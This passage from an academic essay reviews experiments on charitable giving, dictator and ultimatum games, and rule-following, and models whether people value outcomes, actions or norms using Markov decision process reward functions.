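Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran this test with 85 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had been hit by a severe fire. A research foundation gave a fixed sum to buy books for the child, and the student could add to it. The instructions said that nobody else would provide books, so each student controlled the final total. Each student made six decisions, with $40 or $46 to divide and a foundation gift of $4, $10, $28 or $34. The researchers then picked one decision at random and carried it out.

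Students gave $20.82 on average. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell by the same $6, crowding out was 97 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, it was 82 per cent. These estimates account for students who gave nothing or everything and so could not have given less or more. An experiment with only the small foundation gifts would have shown pure altruism, and one with only the large gifts would have shown a mixture.

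The mixed model predicts the fall in crowding out, but the evidence for that fall is moderate (p = 0.07). A related comparison gave a clearer result. When the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same, each extra dollar from the foundation reduced her gift by about 64 cents at the low level and 42 cents at the high level. Pure warm glow predicts no reduction, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues rejected that prediction at both levels.

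For the average student, they estimated h at 0.594 and k at 0.021, so warm glow made up only about 3 per cent of the combined weight. The model classified 37 students as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as caring only about their own gift. It could not classify the other seven, most of whom had given everything or nothing in all six decisions. The individual estimates are rough because each student made only six decisions.

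On this evidence, most students cared mainly about what the child would receive, which favours the outcome view. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues warn against assuming the same for every cause, and expect their estimates to apply better to other humanitarian charities than to causes such as a donor's old university.

A small k can still matter for large charities. The model implies that, for a donor with the average student's weights and $40 to divide, concern for the total stops affecting further gifts once others have given more than about $62. This may help explain why studies of real donations find much less crowding out than laboratory experiments do. One review found that a dollar of government spending displaced between half a cent and 35 cents of private giving. But donors may not notice government grants, and charities may change their fundraising when they receive them, so the field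 data don't isolate donors' motives.

People's giving also depends on what they count as a gift. In a 2005 experiment, the economists Eckel, Grossman and Johnston gave people either $18, with $2 for a charity, or $15, with $5 for the charity. When people were told only these amounts, the larger sum for the charity did not crowd out their own gifts. It crowded them out completely when people were told that they had started with $20 and had paid a tax to the charity. The payoffs were identical under both descriptions, so a preference over final amounts of money cannot explain the difference.

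Eckel and colleagues interpret both results as warm glow, assuming that people who know about the tax enjoy having paid it. In Andreoni's model, however, a tax does not produce the warm glow of a voluntary gift. If paying a compulsory tax feels as good as giving, people value having their own money go to the charity, whether or not they chose to send it. An action-based reward for giving would not cover that case.

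### Gifts that leave the total unchanged

A more direct test is to make the charity's total independent of the gift. Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, did this with students at Saint Cloud State University. Each student chose one of ten charities, to which the proctor running the session would give $10. The student then received another $10 and could pass any part of it to the same charity. For every dollar she passed, the proctor gave a dollar less. The instructions stated in capital letters that the charity would receive neither more nor less than $10. (The final session used $15 in place of $10.)

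A pure altruist has no reason to give anything here. Yet of the 102 students whose answers to a later question showed that they understood the rules, 57 per cent gave something, and the average gift was about 20 per cent of the money. The 43 per cent who gave nothing don't refute the action view, since they may value giving, but less than the money. Crumpler and Grossman note that the test can confirm that warm glow exists but can't rule it out.

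People gave 30 to 50 per cent in comparable experiments where gifts did raise the charity's total. Crumpler and Grossman infer that warm glow accounts for a substantial part of charitable giving, but there are several reasons to doubt that it accounts for as much as their figures suggest.

Confusion is one of them, because a student who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving too much. About 28 per cent of those who answered the later question got it wrong. Crumpler and Grossman excluded these students from the main result, but some of the rest may have understood the rules only when they reached the question. From the third session on, students took a short quiz about the rules before deciding. Among those who understood, the share who gave fell from 77 per cent in the first two sessions to 51 per cent in the later ones, though the average gift did not fall. Donors in the first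 two sessions could also have their names listed on a letter to the charity, so the quiz may not explain the whole drop.

Some students may also have given because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, or because they wanted to save the proctor money, a possibility that Crumpler and Grossman credit to a referee. Every dollar a student passed left the charity's total unchanged and saved the proctor a dollar, so the payoffs were those of a dictator game with the proctor as recipient. In Engel's meta-study, dictators gave away 28 per cent on average, more than the students gave here. People may feel less generous towards a proctor than towards a fellow student, but concern for the proctor's money could in principle explain the whole result without any reward for giving, which is a problem for the action view.

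Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' function predicts that a donor gives a share k / (1 − h) of her money when the charity's total is fixed. With their average weights from Pittsburgh, this is 0.021 / 0.406, or about 5 per cent, a quarter of what Crumpler and Grossman found. The comparison is crude, because the students and charities were different and the average hides the few people who cared only about their own gift. Still, the two experiments together suggest that people do value giving itself, but that 20 per cent is probably too high an estimate of what they will pay for it.

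Neither experiment varied a norm. Most people in these universities had presumably learned that one should give to good causes. That norm would explain why giving felt worthwhile even when it achieved nothing, but an unlearned pleasure in giving would explain it equally well.

### Warm glow and self-image

The main objection to the action view is that people who seem to value giving may really value thinking well of themselves. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have developed this idea in models of identity and self-signalling. In these models, people are unsure what their own values are and infer them from what they remember doing. A gift is then partly a signal to oneself. A donor who wants to believe that she is generous gives in order to acquire or keep that belief. The belief is part of the state she reaches, so one can write her reward as state-based:

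R(s, a, s') = own dollars + 5 if, in s', she believes that she is generous

On this interpretation, Crumpler and Grossman's donors were pursuing an outcome after all. Giving was only their way of reaching it.

Even so, Fehr and Schmidt's form of the outcome view cannot explain the gifts in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, because a preference over what the charity and the student end up with predicts no gift. A defender of the outcome view would have to add the donor's beliefs about herself to the state, and those beliefs are about what she has done.

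The self-image explanation must also explain why giving makes people think well of themselves. A donor who understood the rules knew that her gift would not bring the charity another cent, so it was poor evidence that she cared about cancer patients or hungry children and better evidence that she was someone who gives her share. For that to please her, she must already think that giving one's share is good. Her pleasure seems to depend on her approving of the act, so it can't fully explain why she approves of it.

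This reply is weaker if the standard belongs to other people. A donor might see no value in giving itself but want to see herself as generous because she has learned that others admire generosity. She would act like someone who had internalised a norm of giving, but under the definition used so far she has not, since she values giving only for its effect on her self-image. The objection therefore weakens the claim that her gift shows internalisation more than it weakens the claim that she doesn't care about the charity's total.

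One way to separate the motives is to look at which options people want to have. Evren and Minardi (2011) define warm glow as behaviour that serves others and that the actor values in itself, apart from its social implications. They argue that a person who experiences it values being free to act selfishly, even if she plans not to, because a gift she was forced to make would not give her the same satisfaction. Someone who gives only to escape guilt should be glad to lose the selfish option. This test distinguishes warm glow from guilt but not from self-signalling, because a person learns nothing about her character from a gift she could not have avoided.

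A test involving memory would better distinguish self-signallers from people who value the act of giving. A self-signaller has less reason to give if she knows she will soon forget the gift, because it can do little for her later opinion of herself, but someone who values the act has as much reason as before. A self-signaller would also benefit from a false memory of having given, while someone who values giving would gain nothing from it, because she never gave.

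## Rewards that depend on context and rewards for following the norm as such

So far, both views have assumed a fixed reward, either for equality or for giving. But few people follow norms that simply. Someone who splits a windfall with a stranger may keep everything she wins from a friend at cards, and someone who moves abroad may start tipping as the locals do within a week. To describe such people, a theorist has to decide whether the reward attaches to an outcome or an action, whether it applies in all states or only some, and whether it is for something concrete, such as an equal split, or for following whatever norm is in force.

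The answers can combine in any way. The table shows what a person who shares a kitchen might value under each combination.

| | Something concrete | Whatever the norm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, in all states | A clean kitchen, whoever cleans it | The kitchen being as the house rules require, whoever sees to it |
| Outcome, in some states | A clean kitchen when guests are coming | The kitchen being as the rules require, while most flatmates support the rules |
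| Action, in all states | Washing her own dishes | Doing whatever the rules require of her |
| Action, in some states | Washing her own dishes if the others wash theirs | Doing whatever the rules require of her if the others do |

A rule can prescribe an outcome. Suppose a house rule requires the kitchen to be clean by midnight, no matter who cleans it. A flatmate who values the kitchen being as the rule requires is content if someone else has cleaned it, but one who values complying with the rule herself gets no reward if the kitchen was clean before she arrived. So a norm about an outcome can give people an action-based reward.

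In a Markov decision process, the starting state s carries the context. For a person who values an action, the possibilities are:

- Concrete, in all states: R = own dollars + b if a is "divide equally"
- Concrete, in some states: R = own dollars + b if a is "divide equally" and s is a state where the reward applies
- Abstract rule: R = own dollars + b if a = n(s), where n(s) is the action that the norm prescribes in s

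For a person who values outcomes, the condition on a becomes a condition on s'. Under the abstract rule, the rewarded action changes from state to state, but the value of complying stays at b. If a person with this reward moves to a country with different norms, she has to learn a new n(s), but she doesn't have to learn to value anything new.

### Following a norm only if others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed the best-known account of context-dependent norm-following in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a person prefers to follow a social norm only if she believes that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them think she ought to follow it (a normative expectation). These thresholds vary from person to person. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on social norms illustrates this account with an honest community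 that a large group of thieves moves into. Once people stop expecting honesty from each other, they no longer see a reason to be honest.

Bicchieri turned this into a utility function. Let σ stand for the strategies that all the players choose, and πᵢ(σ) for the resulting payoff to player i. Then:

Uᵢ(σ) = πᵢ(σ) − kᵢ × max {πₘ(σ₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(σ₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(σ), 0}

Here Nⱼ(σ₋ⱼ) is what player j should do under the norm, given what everyone else is doing. The difference in the brackets is how much another player, m, loses because j did something else. The maximum is the largest such loss across all violations and all players other than the violator. The penalty is this loss multiplied by kᵢ, player i's sensitivity to the norm.

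In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The norm is to cooperate with people who cooperate, and it doesn't cover how to treat people who defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 3k and cooperating is worth 3, so a person cooperates if her k is above two-thirds. If the other player defects, she does better by defecting, however large her k is.

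Usually she doesn't know what he will do. If p is the probability that he cooperates, cooperating is the better choice when:

p > (3k + 1) / (6k − 1)

If k is 1, she needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that he will cooperate before she does, and if k is 2, about 64 per cent sure. Her values are the same in a trusting community and in one full of thieves, but she cooperates only in the trusting one.

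Bicchieri's function doesn't fit neatly into either the outcome view or the action view. She measures the penalty by somebody's loss, which is an outcome, but the penalty applies only if somebody has broken a norm. A person with this function wouldn't mind if a computer left the other player with nothing, though an inequity-averse person would. If someone broke a norm without causing anyone a loss, the penalty would be zero, whereas on the action view the breach itself would matter.

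Some writers would deny that a conditional preference is internalised. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that internalised norms become part of the personality. If so, according to the encyclopedia entry, expectations about other people should make no difference. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, similarly hold that someone who has fully acquired a norm is intrinsically motivated to follow it and to enforce it on others. They accept Bicchieri's explanation for the norms she studies but argue that it covers too few norms. Under the definition used so far, though, a conditional reward can count as internalised. A person may value cooperating with cooperators for its own sake, just as she may enjoy dancing only with a partner. Conformity that depends on others because they might punish her would not count, since their expectations would then affect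 her forecasts and not her rewards.

These two kinds of reward are hard to tell apart in experiments. In a 2010 ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, the proposer could offer $5 each, offer $8 for herself and $2 for the responder, or let a coin decide between the two. Most players believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often in the condition where responders could see that it had been used. When responders couldn't tell whether the coin or the proposer had chosen the $8 split, proposers most often chose that split directly. A reward for fair procedures that applied in all states would have led them to choose the coin in both conditions. But responders could refuse, and were more likely to do so when the proposer had visibly chosen the greedy offer, so either the proposers' values or their predictions about refusal could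 explain the change.

### When the dictator can also take

In dictator games, the giver need not fear refusal, because the other player cannot reject the offer. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List gave both players $5 and the dictator a further $5, which she could share. In this standard version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. List let other dictators choose from the same gifts or take $1 from the other player, and only 35 per cent gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, 10 per cent gave anything.

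The share of people who gave money in the dictator game fell by half when taking $1 became possible. Inequity aversion and most similar theories imply that it should stay the same. A dictator who gives $1 in the standard game prefers giving $1 to giving nothing, and a new option to take $1 should not reverse that preference. She could still switch to taking if she liked taking best, giving second and doing neither least, but these theories rule out that pattern because in them a dictator's utility rises up to her favourite division and falls after it.

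List's experiment counts against a fixed warm glow, or a fixed reward for the size of the gift, as much as it counts against a fixed reward for the final division. If giving a dollar brings a certain pleasure, it should bring the same pleasure whether or not the dictator could have taken a dollar. The result is compatible with a reward that depends on the available options, which the model allows because those options are part of the state s. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do when she can only give, but it looks restrained when she can take $5.

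In *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), Nicholas Bardsley reported the same reversal in his own experiments and suggested that people may give because the experimenter seems to want them to, which researchers call experimenter demand. A person who receives money and a form that lists only ways of giving it away can guess what the experiment is about. If the form also lists ways of taking, she will guess differently. Bardsley left open whether this explanation is right or whether people evaluate an option differently when the alternatives change.

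His suggestion overlaps with norm-following, because someone who asks herself what a situation calls for, and then does it, behaves much as the abstract rule predicts. It is unclear whether she is following a norm of her group or the wishes of a researcher. List's data can't settle this, although he found that most dictators neither gave nor took when both players had earned their money by working. A norm of respecting earnings forbids taking, whereas an experimenter who offers a chance to take money might seem to invite it.

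### Paying to leave unseen

In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested whether people would pay to escape a dictator game. Each dictator first decided how to divide $10 with another player. Before the experimenters carried out the decision, they offered her $9 to leave. If she accepted, the other player would get nothing and would never learn that there had been a game. In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators took the $9, and in the second, 9 of 21 did.

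No theory based only on final payoffs can explain why a dictator would leave the game with $9 when the other player gets nothing. A dictator who wants money could keep all $10, and one who also cares about the other player could keep $9 and pass on $1. With Fehr and Schmidt's function, leaving is worth 9 − 9β, keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β, and passing on $1 is worth 9 − 8β. Leaving is never the best of the three when β is between 0 and 1.

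A positive reward for sharing doesn't explain it either. Suppose a dictator gets a bonus of b for an equal split. If b is more than 5, splitting is worth more than $10 to her, and if it is less, keeping the $10 is best. She has no reason to leave for $9 in either case. But a penalty can explain leaving:

R = own dollars − 6 if she passes less than half and the other player knows that she could have shared

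Keeping everything is then worth 4, splitting equally is worth 5 and leaving is worth 9. Such a person leaves if she can. In an ordinary dictator game, where she has to play, she splits the money and so appears generous.

The condition about the other player's knowledge matters. In the private version of the game in Dana and colleagues' second study, the other player would never find out where any money had come from, and only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave. If people had disliked the act of keeping the money regardless of who knew, they should have wanted to leave the private game too.

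Anthropologists have reported similar behaviour outside the laboratory. The encyclopedia entry cites Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the kill. This behaviour is expected if the norm imposes a penalty in states that people can avoid. People who valued sharing itself would have no reason to avoid chances to share.

It is harder to tell whether the penalty comes from an internalised norm. A dictator may feel bound by a norm only towards people who expect something of her, as Bicchieri proposes, or she may just dislike disappointing people or being judged by them. Either way, the players who left did not have an unconditional reward for sharing that outweighed the money. Most players stayed, and some of them may have had such a reward.

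### A reward for doing what is appropriate

If the available options and other people's knowledge can both change what giving means, a theorist could end up writing a new reward function for every experiment. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, proposed a single function that covers many of them:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ × N(a)

V(π(a)) is the value of the money that action a brings, N(a) is how socially appropriate people consider the action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about behaving appropriately. In Markov decision process terms, N depends on both the state and the action. Each person's γ stays the same from game to game, so this is an abstract-rule reward.

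If N were inferred from behaviour, the function could explain any choice, so Krupka and Weber measured N separately. They described a dictator game to people who were not playing it and asked them to rate each possible action from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Raters earned money if their answer matched the most common answer in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion, and people can only coordinate on an answer if they share a view of what is appropriate. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave much the same ratings, which suggests that players don't adjust their ratings to favour themselves.

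Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game with the same possible payoffs. In one, the dictator started with all $10. In the other, each player started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. Raters judged it worse to take the other player's $5 than to withhold $5 from someone who had nothing, and dictators behaved more generously in the version with taking. The ratings also helped predict how behaviour changed across dictator games published by other researchers. The weights on money and appropriateness were fairly constant across experiments, as we would expect if people carry a general concern for norms from one situation to the next.

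The economists Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov accept this general approach, but object that the theory places no limits on what a norm can be if researchers have to measure a new N for every game. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (2020), they therefore try to derive N from the payoffs. For each possible outcome, they add up every player's dissatisfaction, which is how much more she would have had under each of the other possible outcomes. The outcome with the least total dissatisfaction is the norm and scores 1, and the one with the most scores −1.

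List's standard game illustrates this, if the options go up in whole dollars. If the dictator passes nothing, she has $10 and the other player has $5. She has no dissatisfaction, because she could not have done better. He could have had $6, $7, $8, $9 or $10, so his dissatisfaction, and the total, is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If she passes $2, she has $8 and he has $7. Her dissatisfaction is then 1 + 2 = 3 and his is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, for a total of 9. These are the highest and lowest totals of any option, so passing nothing scores −1 and passing $2 scores 1.

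Adding options to take money changes these scores. The table shows how appropriate it is to pass nothing in each of List's games, and what a dictator does if she values money at face value and has a γ of 3 (an arbitrary value).

| What the dictator may do | Appropriateness of passing nothing | Choice when γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | −1 | Gives $2 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 0.11 | Gives $1 |
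| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 1 | Takes $2 |

This dictator switches from giving to taking without any change in her values, as many of List's participants seem to have done. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov score outcomes, not actions, so she is rewarded for whatever outcome the norm calls for, as in the upper-right cell of the kitchen table.

Because the possible outcomes are the same in Krupka and Weber's two games, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's basic theory assigns both games the same norm, yet people rated taking as worse than withholding. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that the basic theory leaves out ownership, and propose giving more weight to the dissatisfaction of people with a prior claim to the money. That would help, but the norm would then depend on who had what beforehand as well as on who ends up with what.

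Raúl López-Pérez proposed another function of this family in *Aversion to norm-breaking* (2008). In his model, a norm divides the actions open to a player into permitted and forbidden ones. Someone who has internalised the norm suffers psychologically when she does something forbidden, and she suffers more the more other players have kept to the norm. This captures some of what Bicchieri means by conditional preferences, because a player suffers little from breaking a norm if everyone else breaks it too.

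López-Pérez's penalty for breaking a norm does not depend on how far a person departs from it. If the norm is to pass $5, a dictator who passes $4 incurs the same penalty as one who passes nothing, so she should either pass $5 or keep everything. The linear version of Fehr and Schmidt's model also had trouble explaining gifts in between. Krupka and Weber's function explains them more easily, because $4 can be nearly as appropriate as $5. The three theories also differ on violations that hurt nobody. Bicchieri's function gives them no penalty, while López-Pérez's and Krupka and Weber's can give them a large one.

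### Rules that benefit nobody

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov devised a task for this case in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016). Gächter and colleagues modelled their traffic-light task on it, but the original had participants walk a stick figure past five red lights instead of moving a circle past one. In both tasks, waiting cost participants money and helped nobody. Gächter and colleagues report that 62.5 per cent of participants in the original task followed the rule, a rate similar to that in their own task.

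If outcomes are amounts of money, the outcome view implies that nobody in these experiments had a reason to wait. Bicchieri's function, taken literally, also predicts that nobody waits, because jumping a light costs no other player anything. Her wider account does better because it includes people's expectations about others, which affected waiting even though jumping the light had no victim. In one part of the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, participants decided whether to wait under different assumptions about other people. The share who waited rose from 35 per cent when they assumed that hardly anyone disapproved of jumping the light to 56 per cent when they assumed that nearly everyone did. Assumptions about how many others waited had a similar effect, raising the share from 28.5 to 56 per cent.

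Seeing others break the rule also made participants less likely to follow it. Gächter and colleagues showed some participants the recorded movements of up to six others. Among those who repeated the task alone, 77 per cent waited the second time. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered that share by about eight percentage points, and when all six others broke the rule, 55 per cent still waited. Seeing everyone else obey made no significant difference. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) again found that people broke the rules more after seeing others do so.

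Participants waited as often for a cross to disappear from a grey area as they did at a red light. This is evidence against the idea that they waited at the light because they had learned to value that particular action on real roads. In another task that Gächter and colleagues describe, the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. On average, 56 per cent of 1,138 people in five countries followed the rule, and it is unlikely that so many had learned to value putting balls into blue buckets. A general reward for following rules explains all of these results with one assumption.

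Gächter and colleagues also gave the rule a purpose by making jumping the light cancel a $1 donation to the Red Cross. The share who waited rose from 55 to 61 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings for jumping barely changed the share (62 per cent), but a 90 per cent chance raised it to 78 per cent. So most of those who waited when a donation or penalty was at stake would probably have waited anyway. However, a $1 donation is a small stake, so the result is weak evidence about rules that prevent serious harm.

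People may also wait because they do not notice what it costs them. However, most still waited after answering questions about the cost, and participants who did the task three times alone, and saw their money run down each time, waited more often in the second and third rounds than in the first. A larger share of participants waited when they were not asked the questions, which may mean that many people follow a stated rule by default and reconsider only when something draws their attention to the cost. If so, part of the effect comes from habit or from which options people think of, rather than from a reward.

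Experimenter demand is a more serious problem, since the experimenter wrote the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule involves a demand, so they set out to study how people respond to it. This is a fair reply if the question is whether people obey rules, but less convincing if it is whether they have internalised social norms, since no group backs this rule. Participants don't seem to have followed the rule mainly to please the experimenter personally. In a university laboratory, where the experimenters knew who the participants were, 60 per cent waited, compared with 58 per cent of the anonymous online participants who answered the same questions.

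If the tasks measure a general concern for norms, people who wait should also follow norms elsewhere. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that those who waited longer gave more in dictator games, and that groups made up of such people kept up their contributions to a public good while contributions in other groups fell. We would expect this if a single γ applied across tasks. But people who tend to do what researchers seem to want would both wait and give, so experimenter demand could also explain the correlation.

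### A harvest norm that most villagers would change

A field study avoids part of this problem, because the rule existed before the researchers arrived. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the Derung, a people in the mountains of Yunnan in southern China. In the village of Dizhengdang, households often farm a plot together. By tradition they divide the harvest equally between households, even if one household sent more workers than another. Roads and the loss of farmland have since made labour and land more valuable, and most villagers now think a household's share should depend on how many people it sent.

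Yan and colleagues ran an ultimatum game with the people who made each household's farming decisions. Anonymous pairs divided an imagined harvest of 50 jin of rice (25 kilograms). In the main version, the proposer's household had sent two workers and the responder's had sent one. The responder would get about 17 jin if the harvest were divided by labour and 25 under the traditional division. Of the 21 proposers, 57 per cent offered 25 jin.

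Fifteen of the 21 preferred a division by labour, but nine of those fifteen still offered half, so thinking an equal split best doesn't explain their offers. Most players also knew what their neighbours thought. When Yan and colleagues asked 72 players afterwards, 52 named the division by labour as the best, and 51 correctly guessed that most others would too. Responders would have accepted less, since 19 of 20 were willing to take 17 jin, the same number as would take 25.

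Interviews about real harvests gave little sign of enforcement either. Of 17 people asked how they would react if a partner proposed a larger share for himself, 15 said that they would agree, would not be upset and would go on farming with him. Eight proposers in the game preferred a division by labour and believed that most others preferred it too, but offered half anyway. All eight gave tradition as their reason, and one said, "When we do things, we do what we have always been doing."

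These eight people are hard to fit into a theory with a concrete reward. If they valued an equal division between households, they would presumably call it the best division. Krupka and Weber's function also fits them poorly if "appropriate" means what most people think best, since most people thought the division by labour was best. The function does fit them if a division is appropriate because it is customary. The Derung proposers would then have a reward for doing what their group does, whatever that is and whether or not they like it.

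It is less clear that the villagers were following a social norm. Yan and colleagues call the tradition a descriptive norm, one that people follow because others do, not because others think they should. Kelly and Davis hold that someone who has acquired a norm wants to enforce it as well as follow it, and the villagers showed almost no wish to enforce this one. By that standard, the study is evidence that people value tradition, but only indirect evidence about norms that a group enforces.

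The proposers may also have had reasons that they didn't mention. None of them said they worried about refusal, but Yan and colleagues had no direct data on whether they knew that responders would accept less. The game was presented as a harvest division, and the researcher had come to the village to study Derung customs, so some proposers may have been showing her how the Derung do things. People also don't always know why they act as they do, and someone who acted out of habit and then had to give a reason would probably appeal to tradition too.

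Habit is a strong alternative explanation, because in 15 of the 20 real partnerships that divided equally between households, nobody had discussed how to divide the harvest. Yan and colleagues point out that villagers would respond differently to change depending on their motive. If they use the old division only as a default, they could switch to a new one because it is more convenient. If they want to do what others do, they should switch once enough of their neighbours have. If they value the old division as part of being Derung, they would keep to it even after most of the village had given it up.

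## One sharing decision under four reward functions

Suppose a dictator has $10 and only two options. She can split the money equally, or keep eight dollars and give two. Each dollar she keeps is worth 1 to her, and complying with a norm of equal sharing is worth w. What earns her the w depends on her reward function:

- State-based: R = own dollars + w if s' is (5, 5)
- Action-based: R = own dollars + w if a is "split equally"
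- Context-dependent: R = own dollars + w if a is "split equally" and the money is a windfall
- Abstract rule: R = own dollars + w if a is whatever the norm prescribes in s

Here the context-dependent and abstract-rule rewards both attach to acts, so that each differs from the plain action-based reward in only one respect.

If the money is a windfall and the norm prescribes an equal split, all four dictators value splitting equally at 5 + w and keeping eight dollars at 8, so they split equally if w is above 3. To tell the four dictators apart, a researcher has to change what the choice leads to, what the norm prescribes or where the money came from.

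### Why one environment is not enough

The same difficulty arises in much more complicated environments. As long as the transition function T stays fixed, every reward for outcomes has an equivalent reward for actions that leads to the same choices. To find it, take the state-based reward R(s') and average it over the states that an action might lead to:

A(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') × R(s'), summed over all s'

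A is an action-based reward, because it depends only on s and a. Let V(s') be the value of the best action available in s', or zero if the game is over. Under the state-based reward, the action value is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') × [R(s') + γV(s')] = A(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s') × V(s')

If A replaces R, the action value becomes:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s') × [A(s, a) + γV(s')] = A(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s') × V(s')

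The last step works because A is the same for every s' and the probabilities add up to 1. The two results are equal if V is the same under both rewards. Only end states follow the last choice in the game, and their V is zero under both rewards. Each action at that choice therefore has the same Q under both, so V, the Q of the best action, is also the same. This argument then applies to the choice before, and so on back to the start. A person who values outcomes and a person who values actions according to A will therefore always choose alike.

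In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also remark that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality in a fixed MDP.

An action-based reward can't always be converted into a state-based one. If a computer will equalise any division the dictator makes, an action-based reward can still favour one of her options, but a state-based reward can't unless the states also record what she did. So within a single environment, action-based rewards fit every choice that state-based rewards fit, and some others.

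However, A contains the probabilities in T. If T changes, someone who values outcomes keeps the same R, but the action-based reward needed to reproduce her choices changes. A theorist who claims that she has valued the act all along has to explain why its value has changed.

### A choice that may not take effect

Suppose a computer carries out the dictator's choice with probability p and otherwise imposes the 8/2 division. Choosing to keep eight dollars is worth 8 whatever the computer does. For the state-based dictator, choosing the equal split is worth p(5 + w) + 8(1 − p). For the action-based dictator, it is worth 5p + 8(1 − p) + w, because she gets her w even if the computer overrules her. The advantage of choosing the equal split is therefore:

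- State-based: p(w − 3)
- Action-based: w − 3p

If w is 2, neither dictator splits equally in the ordinary game, where p is 1. The state-based dictator doesn't split equally at any p above zero, because p(2 − 3) is negative. The action-based dictator splits equally when p is below 2/3. When p is 1/2, the equal split costs her $1.50 on average and earns her a reward of 2.

The state-based prediction doesn't depend on her attitude to risk or on how much she values each extra dollar. If she prefers the 8/2 division to the equal one, a gamble between the two can't be better for her than 8/2 for certain.

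In a group of people whose w is spread evenly between 0 and 6, half would split equally in the ordinary game. If they all had state-based rewards, that share would stay the same for every p above zero. If they all had action-based rewards, it would rise to 75 per cent at a p of 0.5 and 95 per cent at a p of 0.1. State-based dictators have little at stake when p is small, so they may choose carelessly. If careless people choose at random, they pull the share towards half, so carelessness could explain a rise from 20 to 45 per cent but not a rise well above half.

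### An equal split that is already in place

People with a w above 3 prefer the equal split at every p under both views, so the computer game can distinguish the views only in people who would keep the eight dollars in an ordinary game. A veto game can distinguish them in the others. In this game, a computer has already divided the money equally, and the division stands unless the dictator vetoes it. If she does, she gets eight dollars and the other player gets two.

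With a w of 4, letting the split stand is worth 9 to the state-based dictator and vetoing it is worth 8, so she lets it stand. The action-based dictator doesn't get the 4, because she didn't make the split. Letting it stand is worth 5 to her and vetoing it is worth 8, so she vetoes it, even though she would give up three dollars to make the same split in the ordinary game.

This prediction assumes that letting a split stand doesn't count as splitting equally. If the dictator thinks it does, she gets w for leaving the division alone, which brings the value of doing so to 9. She may also have internalised a prohibition on taking other people's money, and a penalty of more than 3 for breaking it would stop her from vetoing. Someone who lets the split stand could therefore still have an action-based reward, and a researcher would have to find out which acts she thinks the norm covers. A veto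 by someone who splits equally in the ordinary game is more informative. Both games offer her the same two divisions, so if the states record only who has how much, no state-based reward can explain why she prefers (5, 5) in one game and (8, 2) in the other.

### A new norm, and earned money

In a variation, the dictator can also keep seven dollars and give three, and the norm changes to prescribe this division. If w is 4, the abstract-rule dictator values the new division at 7 + 4 = 11, keeping eight dollars at 8 and splitting equally at 5, so she switches as soon as she learns of the change. The action-based dictator still gets 9 from splitting equally, against 8 and 7 from the other options, so she keeps splitting equally, as does the state-based dictator. This variation distinguishes concrete rewards from abstract ones but can't distinguish outcomes from acts.

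Researchers would need to examine the first few decisions after the change, because people with concrete rewards may learn new rewards. Suppose each experience of the new norm moves the reward for the old act a tenth of the way to zero, and the reward for the new act a tenth of the way to 4. After two experiences, the equal split is still the best option, with a value of 8.24 compared with 7.76 for the new division. After three, the new division is slightly better than either alternative, so the action-based dictator switches too.

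The new norm also lets the dictator keep more money, so a switch could look like a convenient excuse. A more demanding norm would avoid this. If it prescribed keeping $4.50 and giving $5.50, the abstract-rule dictator would comply, for a reward of 8.5 rather than 8.

If the context-dependent dictator earned the $10 by working, she gets no w for sharing it, so she keeps eight dollars, for a reward of 8 rather than the 5 she would get from an equal split. The state-based and action-based dictators' rewards don't depend on where the money came from, so they still split it equally, for a reward of 9 rather than 8.

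The abstract-rule dictator does whatever the norm prescribes for earnings. If the norm exempts them, she keeps eight dollars, just like the context-dependent dictator. If both move to a group whose norm requires people to share earnings as well, the abstract-rule dictator starts splitting hers equally, while the context-dependent dictator keeps eight dollars until her values change.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

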